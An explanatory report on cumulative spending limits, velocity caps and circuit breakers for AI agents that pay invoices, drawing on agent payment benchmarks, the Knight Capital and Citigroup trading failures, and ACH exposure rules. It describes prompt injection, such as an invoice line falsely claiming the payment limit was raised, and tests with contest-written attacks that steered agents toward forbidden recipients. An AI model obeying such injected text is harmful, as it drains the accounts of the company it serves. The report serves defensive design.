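# Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers on AI agent transactions

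## Why limits on single payments are not enough

Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers control an AI agent's transactions as a whole. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as payments, through tools. A more familiar control, used for people as well as software, is the approval threshold, the amount above which a single payment needs a person's approval. Because the threshold applies to each payment separately, an agent that keeps every payment below it can move a very large sum before anyone reviews the payments, whether the cause is a fraudster, a software fault or a misread instruction.

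### How an agent pays an invoice

A language model produces only text. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes the loop that turns this text into payments. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software carries it out by calling a tool and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. An agent that pays suppliers might have one tool to fetch an invoice, another to look up the company's payment rules and a third to send a payment order to the bank. No money moves until the third tool runs, so a control can still intervene between the proposal and the order.

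Businesses already use such agents for thousands of payments. Coupa, which makes purchasing software, said in August 2026 that its agent had prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, or about $8,400 a payment, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A person or a separate system must still release the money. In a pilot by Visa and the billing firms BILL and Billtrust, agents start and complete business payments without human authentication, according to Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*.

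All the major US banks use their own AI agents in payments and other businesses, according to *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried in Hindustan Times. But National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup do not let customers' outside agents act in customer accounts.

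### What a check on one payment leaves out

In one test from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, an accounts supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 to a supplier and to approve it if the sum is within the supervisor's limit. The main approval table gives a limit of 100,000 per payment, but a later notice cut it to 50,000 four days before the request. The agent should register the payment, leave it unapproved and refer it to the finance manager. The correct decision depends on the amount, the date and the limit in force. It does not depend on what the supervisor approved that morning, because the limit applies to each payment separately.

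In a hypothetical company, an agent pays supplier invoices, and a person must approve any payment of $10,000 or more. The agent normally makes 12 payments a day, totalling $20,000. One day something goes wrong and it sends 40 payments of $9,500. Each is below the threshold, so the agent pays out $380,000 without anyone's approval, as much as it normally pays in 19 days. A daily limit of $50,000 would have stopped it after five payments totalling $47,500.

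A better check on each payment would not have helped. The fortieth payment can be identical to the first, and a check that reads only the current payment has to treat them alike. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that no check on a single step, however accurate, can evaluate a property that the step does not determine. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, and spends $270 that day. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues work for a vendor of controls for agents, and their worked examples establish that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

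Their paper also distinguishes this failure from a similar one, in which the right rule exists but runs too early. An insurer's rule sends any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software checks an account at $210,000 and passes it, and then a late document adds $75,000. The fix is to run the rule again before the insurer commits itself. In the case of the three purchases, no existing check keeps a running total, so someone has to add one.

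People who set limits for agents do not always limit total spending. In a McKinsey survey of 46,000 bank customers, 72 percent of those who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out a financial task, but they would cap what it approves on its own at $500, according to Reuters' *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*. If that cap applies to each payment, it does not limit how many $499 payments the agent can make.

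### The controls and the failures they catch

Six controls fill the gap between them. The cases in the right-hand column continue the invoice example.

| Control | What it does | A failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative limit | Puts a ceiling on the sum of many transactions over a stated period | Forty payments of $9,500 |
| Velocity cap | Puts a ceiling on the number of transactions in a stated period | 2,000 mistaken payments of $20, which come to $40,000 and fit under the daily limit |
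| Duplicate check | Compares a new payment with those already made or requested | A second payment of the same $1,800 invoice |
| Grouping rule | Adds up payments that share a feature, such as the payee, and applies the approval threshold to the sum | A bill for $28,500 that the agent pays in three parts of $9,500 |
| Circuit breaker | Blocks further actions automatically when a measured condition is met | An agent that sends a rejected payment again and again |
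| Kill switch | Lets a person or a system stop the agent altogether and withdraw its access | A hijacked agent whose payments all look normal |

A limit on total spending is a poor way to detect duplicate payments. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) reports tests in which agents bought financial data from simulated sellers, some of whom asked for payment a second time. Two agents on the same task each had a budget of $0.024 and had spent $0.012 when a seller asked for a second payment. One paid the extra $0.001 and finished at $0.013. The other refused, bought the data from a different seller and finished at $0.022, so the agent that paid twice ended further below its budget. Across the twelve models tested, agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters. The sums were tiny and the researchers' firm sells access to the models, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents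 would pay supplier invoices twice. But a budget would miss a double payment of $1,800 in the same way.

Payment systems usually guard against duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the system carries out repeats of that request only once. The key doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent creates a new request for an invoice it has already paid. Detecting that requires comparing the invoices themselves.

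Grouping rules are meant to catch splitting, or dividing one large transaction into several that each stay below a threshold. They add up payments that share a grouping key, which may be the agent, customer, account or payee, so the result depends on which key is used. If the supplier of the $28,500 order appears in the company's records under two names, the rule computes two smaller sums and may not raise an alarm. Kurady and colleagues list aliases and multiple accounts among the limits of their method, and note that no amount of record-keeping can correct a total based on the wrong grouping.

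Permissions can add up in the same way. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, an agent can hold several spending policies at once, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. One policy might let the agent pay a given vendor up to 100 units of a digital dollar. Ten such policies, each for a different vendor, would together allow 1,000 units. Adding an eleventh policy with a lower overall ceiling would not help, because the other ten would still let the payments through. A limit on the agent's total spending has to apply to every payment, whichever policy allows it.

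Any of these limits can be hard, meaning it blocks the transaction, or soft, meaning it triggers a warning and can be overridden. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that combines the two to control what a company's staff spend on language models. It sends an email at 90 percent of the monthly allowance and blocks further spending at 100 percent. Under the same rules, the invoice agent would trigger a warning at $45,000, which it passes with its fifth payment of $9,500. The sixth could follow within seconds, so a warning alone protects the company only if somebody reads it in that time.

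Exceptions quickly weaken a hard limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents spend on computing, considers giving an agent one more turn to write up its work after its budget runs out. This would raise the real limit by an unknown amount, so the paper reserves the extra turn within the budget instead. A company that wants room for urgent invoices could likewise reserve $5,000 of its $50,000 limit rather than allow $5,000 on top. The paper's external kill switch gives the agent no chance to wind down.

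Hard limits also block payments that the company wants. In experiments with *APEX* (2026), a system through which agents pay for access to online services, a spending policy cut spending by 27.3 percent, or $150, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to deliberate blocking of requests that exceeded the budget. A budget applies whether or not a purchase is useful, so some of the savings may come from blocking purchases that the user would have wanted.

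### Fixed and rolling windows

Every cumulative limit and velocity cap applies over a period, or window. A fixed window resets at a set time, such as midnight. A rolling window always covers the same length of time up to the present, such as the last 24 hours.

Suppose the $50,000 daily limit resets at midnight. The agent sends five payments of $9,500 at 23:55 and five more at 00:05. Each group totals $47,500 and falls on a different calendar day, so all ten payments go through and the agent sends $95,000 in ten minutes. With a rolling window, the software counts all payments from the previous 24 hours. At 00:05 that total is already $47,500, which leaves only $2,500, so the next $9,500 payment has to wait until the first group is 24 hours old. In general, a fixed daily window can let through almost twice its limit in a short time if the payments fall on either side of the reset.

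The rolling window has drawbacks too. The software must store the time and amount of every recent payment, while a fixed window needs only a running total. A rolling limit can also delay legitimate payments. Suppose the company pays $30,000 of invoices at four on Monday afternoon and another $30,000 at nine on Tuesday morning. A $50,000 daily limit that resets at midnight allows both runs. A rolling 24-hour limit of $50,000 blocks part of the second run until four on Tuesday afternoon, when Monday's payments drop out of the count.

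### How much can still be lost

A cumulative limit gives the company a figure for the worst case. Let L be the limit, C the sum that the counter shows when the agent goes wrong, and U the payments that have already gone through but that the counter has not yet recorded when it lets the last payment pass. Within one window, the further loss is at most:

(L − C) + U

Suppose the agent goes wrong at noon, when the counter stands at $12,000. The remaining $38,000 under the limit is enough for exactly four payments of $9,500. If the counter is up to date, the loss stops at $38,000. If it has missed two more payments of $9,500, for example because they were requested at the same moment, U is $19,000 and the loss can reach $57,000.

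Slow recording can also defeat a daily limit. The daily total in *APEX* includes only payments that have reached settlement, so a mere request for payment does not use up the budget. But if invoices settle overnight, such a counter would stay at zero all day, and all forty payments of $9,500 would pass. The company needs to track its exposure, the amount it could still lose on transactions already made or promised but not finally settled.

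The remedy is a reservation, which sets aside part of the limit when a payment is requested, before it settles. In a worked example in *Provable Compliance* (2026), a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. When it asks to pay $3,800, the system first reserves that amount and then uses up a single-use authority to pay. *AESP* restores the reserved amount to the limit only if signing fails, because an agent that holds a signed payment could still send it later.

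A daily limit does not cap losses over several days. An agent that makes its ordinary $20,000 of payments each day and diverts another $28,500 stays under the $50,000 limit, but it takes $199,500 in a week. A second limit over a longer period, like the monthly one in *Provable Compliance*, caps the accumulated loss, and a person who compares the payments with the invoices may notice the diversion before the agent reaches that limit.

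### Why the check runs outside the model

If a company writes the daily limit into the agent's instructions, the model has to keep the tally itself, and it can miscount. It can also be misled by prompt injection, in which text from outside, such as a line on an invoice, contains instructions to the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that the power to pay makes these attacks more damaging. A false statement that the finance department has raised the limit to $500,000 might change what the model proposes. It would not affect a separate program that holds the limit and the running total, provided the agent cannot change either and every payment must pass through that program.

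Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, measured the difference that such a program makes. In a simulated bank, he tested 14 models with attacks that people had written for a public contest. When the model was the only safeguard, 140 of 76,842 runs ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient. With a fixed check between the model and the payment tool, none of 69,297 did, and 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the check. The test concerned who received the money rather than how much went out in total, so it is good evidence for putting a control between the model and the payment tool but does not show whether a given counter adds up correctly.

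The check can sit in the company's payment software or, for digital currencies, in the payment code itself. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, points out that developers can use that code to set spending limits and slow the rate of transactions. In either case, the agent must also be unable to change the limit. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that widens what an agent may do.

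## Knight Capital, Citigroup and limits on automated trading

Stockbrokers faced runaway order totals long before language models could make payments, because trading software can send thousands of orders in a few seconds. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two failures, at Knight Capital in the United States in 2012 and at Citigroup in London in 2022. Both involved conventional software that carried out fixed instructions. They are still precedents for AI agents because both firms lacked a hard limit on the total, and such a limit works the same way whether a person, a fixed program or a language model produces the orders.

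### How Knight's software lost count

Knight Capital Americas was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for customers and on its own account. One of its systems, SMARS, received customer orders, called parent orders, and split each into smaller child orders that it sent to stock exchanges until it had traded the full number of shares. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the failure. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

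The code belonged to a function called Power Peg. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. That counter was in effect a cumulative limit, grouped by customer order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would not detect that an order was complete if it was activated.

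In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for retail investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

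The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Each order produced nearly 19,000 trades on average, but the average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on trade size would have helped little. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

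### The totals that Knight's staff could see

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails concerned separate orders for trading before the opening, but the missed server had caused these errors too. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

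Trades that matched no unfilled customer order went into a holding account called the 33 Account, so the surplus shares collected there. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, and senior staff saw large positions building up in it when trading opened. But Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop new orders.

The staff were watching a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had happened. PMON did not show the limits, so staff had to know that the account's limit was $2 million to realise that it had passed it. The tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

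A person had very little time to respond. Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that rate, Knight would have passed a $2 million limit in less than a second, and a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. Knight's eventual loss was about 7 percent of its positions, and 7 percent of $200 million is $14 million. The actual loss under that limit would have depended on which stocks Knight held and how many orders were still open, but even an automatic limit that high could have prevented most of the loss.

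Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and it left its technology team to find the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. Knight made the problem worse in one attempted repair, when it removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and further customer orders then activated it there too. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. In this report's terms, they needed a kill switch and a rule for using it before they began to diagnose the fault.

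### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already subject to a rule that required automatic cumulative limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and its first parts took effect in July 2011. It applies to broker-dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system, a private venue for trading securities. The table compares the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) with the SEC's findings on Knight.

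| Part of the rule | What the broker must do | The SEC's finding on Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Keep a documented system of risk controls and supervisory procedures | Breach: incomplete description of its controls, and inadequate procedures for installing code and handling incidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold in the aggregate | Breach: no firm-wide threshold that could stop orders |
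| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject erroneous orders by price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates | Breach: no adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS |
| (c)(2) | Ensure compliance with other trading rules, and restrict who can use the trading systems | No finding under this part |
| (d) | Keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with a limited exception for some regulatory checks | No finding under this part |
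| (e) | Review the controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify them | Breach: reviews that overlooked a possible failure of SMARS, and a defective certificate |

The aggregate threshold in part (c)(1)(i) is the rule's closest equivalent to a cumulative limit on an agent's payments. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, specifies that brokers must count orders towards the threshold as they enter them. This has the same effect as a reservation on an agent's budget. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades and block further orders once those had passed the limit, because a firm can build up exposure very quickly through orders that have not yet traded.

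Counting every open order in full can overstate the risk. Some trading strategies place many orders and expect only a few to trade, so the SEC lets a broker discount open orders using a tested model that predicts how many will trade. If the model predicts that a fifth of $10 million in open orders will trade, the broker could count $2 million. The broker must keep checking the model's accuracy. But the discount relies on the usual pattern of trading, and the limit matters most when software departs from that pattern.

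A broker connected to several exchanges also needs a limit on the total across all of them. In the SEC's example, a customer has an overall limit of $1 million and access to five venues. The broker may give each venue its own limit of $200,000, which removes the need for a shared counter, but it may not move the unused part of one venue's limit to another. A customer who wants to trade $300,000 at one venue and nothing elsewhere would be stopped at $200,000, with $800,000 of the overall limit unused. A company whose agent pays through several banks could divide its daily limit in the same way, but this would also hold up some legitimate payments.

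The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rules out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets an order that breaches a limit reach the exchange and then immediately tries to cancel it, because the order could trade before the cancellation arrives. A broker may raise a limit after orders have been blocked for hitting it, but must first consider whether the change is appropriate and must record its reasons. The broker must consider a customer's trading in all markets when setting the limit, but only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems count towards it. A firm can therefore stay within the limit while futures and swaps increase its total exposure.

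Part (c)(1)(ii) catches mistakes that a limit on value can miss. In one of the SEC's examples, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so only a comparison with the market price reveals the mistake. Duplicate orders are harder to identify as mistakes, because a customer may want two identical orders. Commenters warned that brokers would reject legitimate orders, and the SEC left the test flexible in response. It expects a broker to consider the customer's type, trading patterns and past orders.

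Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before SMARS, but the fault arose inside it. Knight had no control that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which would have exposed the surplus. It limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the market's best quotes, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the opening and meant them for the opening auction. A check on an agent's payments likewise has to cover the last step before the order reaches the bank, or a fault after the check can bypass it.

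Knight's annual reviews missed the gap because compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. They had reason to consider this after October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

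Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, apart from the SEC's jurisdiction. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's loss from the failure.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading firm had more automatic controls than Knight's router, and ten years later they stopped most of a mistaken order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, describes the events in its *Final Notice* (2024). On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket, or group, of European shares worth $58 million. The order-entry system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At $7,684.40 a unit, that comes to about $446 billion,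 close to the $444 billion the notice gives for the basket.

A missing price then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but its data feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

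The basket contained 349 separate orders. The table follows them through the firm's systems.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader overrode the other warnings and sent the rest on | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
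| The remaining orders went forward for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The others stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The order counts add up exactly, but subtracting the rounded values would leave $26 billion in the last row, where the FCA gives $24.6 billion. By the time the trader cancelled, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares from 283 of the 284 orders, since most had partly traded before a control suspended them.

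Both hard blocks in the order-entry system applied to single orders. One stopped any order above $2 billion, and the other stopped any order above 200 million shares. Together they removed more than half of the basket, but they could not limit its total value. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have reached almost $698 billion without triggering the dollar block.

The system did have a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but it was soft. The missing data affected this limit too, so the warning showed that the system could not find the basket's total value instead of giving the figure. The warning was also at the bottom of a list of 711, of which the screen showed 18 at a time. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises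 the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down.

A second box showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Better layout would have helped with the 711 warnings, but this total was in plain view and was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. Frequent warnings may have made traders at the firm pay less attention to them. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter and said it appeared often because of problems with market data. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in the order-entry system were appropriate.

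Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013. The limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident and would have cancelled the whole basket, but the firm had never extended it to London. London had a hard block on individual orders, set at 95 percent of the average number of the company's shares traded in a day. The block covered orders sent straight to exchanges but not those that went through the firm's trading algorithms. The FCA found that extending it to those orders would also have stopped every order in the basket.

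### Why only $1.4 billion was sold

After the override, the basket went to software that split the sales into small pieces and spread them over the day, which gave the remaining controls time to work. Four of them suspended 242 orders, and most of the resulting alerts came from a velocity cap on the rate of messages. The firm had no hard limit on the basket's total, but this cap still held back much of the basket.

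A control on price movements did much less. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved 15 percent from its level when the order arrived, and it suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised the trigger from 5 percent in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the COVID pandemic, and did not review it again until after the incident. The FCA concluded that the old setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. A company that raises an agent's limit for a busy period could make the same mistake, unless the higher limit expires automatically.

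The staff monitoring the orders did not stop them. The staff who normally monitored these trades were on leave, and a desk that usually handled outside clients' orders had taken over at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, each for an order above $25 million, but did not pass them on. As European markets fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. Another monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about message rates. That team sent an e-mail about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

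The trader had found the mistake by looking at a total. At 09:07 a risk screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing rapidly, when the client's trade should have produced a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. The trader found the error in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the firm had been selling for almost 14 minutes, and the incident cost it $48 million.

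Within two weeks Citigroup had restored the 5 percent price trigger and cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also added the block on daily trading volume that London had lacked, and a $4 billion hard limit on the total value of a basket. The lower limit on single orders would not have been enough without the one on the total, since 349 orders of $250 million still come to more than $87 billion. Even the new total is about 69 times the basket that the trader meant to sell. A basket entered as $580 million because of one extra zero would stay under the $4 billion limit, and the firm would again depend on a soft warning at $100 million. A hard limit high enough for the largest legitimate trade also allows large errors in ordinary trades, and a single daily limit has the same problem when it has to cover a company's busiest day.

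### Earlier failures at the same firm

The PRA judged the 2022 incident more severely because Citigroup had already had several warnings. One came in May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required matching orders to buy and sell them. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff saw the rejected purchase and split it into orders of 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. The larger one went through just before the closing auction ended, but the smaller one was too late, and nobody noticed the rejected sale in time. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

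The exchange's limit applied to each order, and the staff divided the purchase because that was the obvious way to complete the client's request. They did not intend to evade a safeguard. Citigroup's review concluded that its software should have been able to split such orders automatically. An agent told to complete a large payment could also split it after a rejection, without any bad motive.

An incident in May 2021 was much closer to Knight's. Citigroup's software went into a loop and sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By 14:45, when technicians had cancelled the parent order, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Generating that many at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the loop had probably been running for ten minutes or more before the exchange noticed.

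Citigroup had a control against duplicate orders but had accidentally switched it off. In January 2021 the business had asked to remove checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the duplicate check on child orders, along with checks on volume and price. The disabled control produced no alerts, so the staff who monitored the software saw nothing wrong. A lack of alerts can mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that the control has stopped working, and the only way to find out is to test the control with an order it should reject.

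The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each trading system separately and not following an order through all of them, which could have revealed gaps between their controls. Some limits were also too easy to change. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum order value in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the approval the firm's policy required.

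The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61,646,200. Both fines were reduced by 30 percent because the firm settled. The FCA found that the firm had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, to manage its risks adequately and to maintain effective controls on algorithmic trading. To calculate its fine, the FCA took 15 percent of the revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York received the control that London lacked. It reduced that amount by 45 percent, partly because Citigroup had improved its controls, and then applied the settlement discount. The PRA reached similar conclusions about the firm's care, risk management and organisation. The fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised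 the PRA on the case.

### Trading halts and a firm's own limits

Exchanges have automatic stops too, called "circuit breakers," a name software engineers also use for theirs. If prices move too far, an exchange-wide halt stops everyone from trading, including firms that have done nothing wrong. A firm's own limit responds to that firm's orders and stops only those.

A halt can therefore come too late for the firm that caused the problem, or not at all. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks Knight traded, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight made up more than half the trading. In stocks whose prices moved less, Knight could still build up a position without triggering a halt. Knight also bought and sold almost equal amounts overall, so its effects on a broad market index would partly have cancelled out. Citigroup was only selling, and a broad index of European shares outside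 the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes.

The SEC staff's guidance describes halts and similar measures as ways to limit the effects of erroneous trading, while the market access rule is meant to stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. For an agent that pays invoices, only stopping the transaction beforehand is available, because paying the wrong supplier doesn't move a market price that could trigger a halt.

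UK rules also require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill function that cancels all their open orders immediately. The firm operates this function itself, unlike a halt, and somebody usually has to decide to use it, unlike an automatic limit. At Citigroup that decision took almost 14 minutes because nobody knew that the firm's own orders were the problem.

### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

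The SEC has kept the market access rule in place since the Knight case. In July 2025 it asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements with no new costs or deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

In June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which restricts trades at prices worse than the best ones displayed on other exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal includes matching amendments to the market access rule. The original text of the market access rule mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that pass orders between exchanges to comply with Rule 611. Those brokers must still block erroneous and duplicate orders, but they do not have to apply the other controls to this service. The amendments would therefore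 probably affect the exemption and leave the aggregate thresholds unchanged.

The proposal could still change whose limits apply to an order. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) points out that brokers may disconnect from some smaller exchanges and rely on other brokers to reach them. SEC staff have said that the market access rule applies to the broker with the direct connection, which must set a credit limit for the broker that sends it orders. It does not have to set one for each of that broker's customers. The sending broker would then be the grouping key, so one customer's faulty software could use up a limit that many others share.

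## Banking rules that add up payments

Banks also have to decide whose transactions to add up, and over what period. US rules for bank transfers limit the total a company can have sent but not yet settled. Under US cash rules, banks add up a person's deposits or withdrawals over a business day. Under EU rules for contactless cards, they add up spending on a card since its holder last entered a PIN. These rules predate payments by AI agents, but each is a working design for a cumulative limit.

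### Exposure limits on ACH payments

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the US network for batch bank transfers such as wages, bills and supplier payments. A company sends its bank a file of payments, which the bank passes into the network. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, requires the bank to set an exposure limit for each such company. According to The Clearing House's *Do we need to comply with the ODFI Risk Management rules* (2019), the bank must also review the limit periodically, enforce it, and monitor the company's payments and returned payments across several settlement dates, the days on which money moves between banks.

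The bank must add up payments across settlement dates, so it cannot just compare each file with the limit. Suppose a bank gives a company an exposure limit of $100,000, and the company's agent sends a $40,000 file of supplier payments every morning. The bank is committed to each payment once it releases the file, but it doesn't collect the money from the company until the end of the second banking day after the release.

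| Morning | New file | Files not yet settled | Bank's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $40,000 | Monday | $40,000 |
| Tuesday | $40,000 | Monday and Tuesday | $80,000 |
| Wednesday | $40,000 | Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | $120,000 |

Each file is less than half the limit, yet on Wednesday the bank could lose $120,000 if the company failed. The bank can contact the company before releasing the third file, or hold the file until Thursday morning. Monday's file will have settled by then, so the bank's exposure, including the third file, will be $80,000. Holding the file makes the suppliers in it wait an extra day, even if nothing is wrong.

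A payment counts towards this limit until it settles, so the window has no fixed length. That suits the bank, whose credit risk ends when the company pays. The company's risk from a faulty agent continues after settlement, because settled money is harder to get back. An agent that sends $33,000 every working day never has more than $99,000 outstanding in this example, but it pays out $165,000 a week. A company that copies this design would therefore also need a weekly or monthly limit.

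The Clearing House confirms that the rules on exposure limits make no exception for prefunded payments, which the bank sends only after the company has handed over the money. Staff at banks that require prefunding often ask why they need a limit too. Bennett (2025), writing for Nacha in *Why are Exposure Limits So Important?*, answers that prefunding protects the bank if the company cannot pay but does not detect payments that the company never meant to make. A fraudster who takes over a company's account can drain it with fully funded payments. A payroll provider can send the wages twice, and the employer may have enough money to cover both runs. The total over several settlement dates can reveal the second run even when each run looks normal.

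The limit also covers money that the company collects. If the company charges customers by ACH debit and spends the money before their banks return some of the debits, its own bank may have to bear the loss. A control that counted only outgoing payments would miss this risk.

When a payment exceeds the limit, the bank can hold it until the company confirms it, so the software that produced the payment cannot also approve it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the trader who made the mistake also dismissed the warnings about it. Bennett reports that unusual but genuine payments, such as staff bonuses, do exceed the limits, and that most banks and payroll providers say their customers approve them quickly. This account comes from the industry's own association and gives no figures for false alarms or losses prevented.

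Nacha (2026) announced that the maximum for a single same-day ACH payment will rise from $1 million to $10 million on 17 September 2027, and advised banks to consider reassessing some customers' credit limits. Its enforcement panel will continue to handle suspected attempts to evade the maximum. The higher maximum removes one reason to split a large payment, but it lets a single mistake use up far more of a company's exposure limit.

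In addition to exposure limits, Nacha now requires every bank that sends ACH payments, and every business that sent at least 6 million of them in 2023, to have procedures for identifying payments that result from fraud. A further phase of these rules took effect on 19 June 2026, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. Fraud monitoring can establish what is normal for a company, which a dollar limit alone cannot.

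The Federal Reserve lets a bank's account go below zero during the day, because payments arrive and leave at different times, but it caps the overdraft at an amount that generally depends on the bank's capital. A bank that has a $50 million cap and starts the day at zero can send $80 million if it has already received $30 million, but only $50 million if it has received nothing. Netting incoming payments against outgoing ones makes sense for the Federal Reserve, since incoming money reduces what it could lose. Netting would be a mistake in a limit on an invoice agent, because a $30,000 receipt from a customer is no evidence that the agent's next $30,000 of payments are correct.

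### Cash transactions over $10,000

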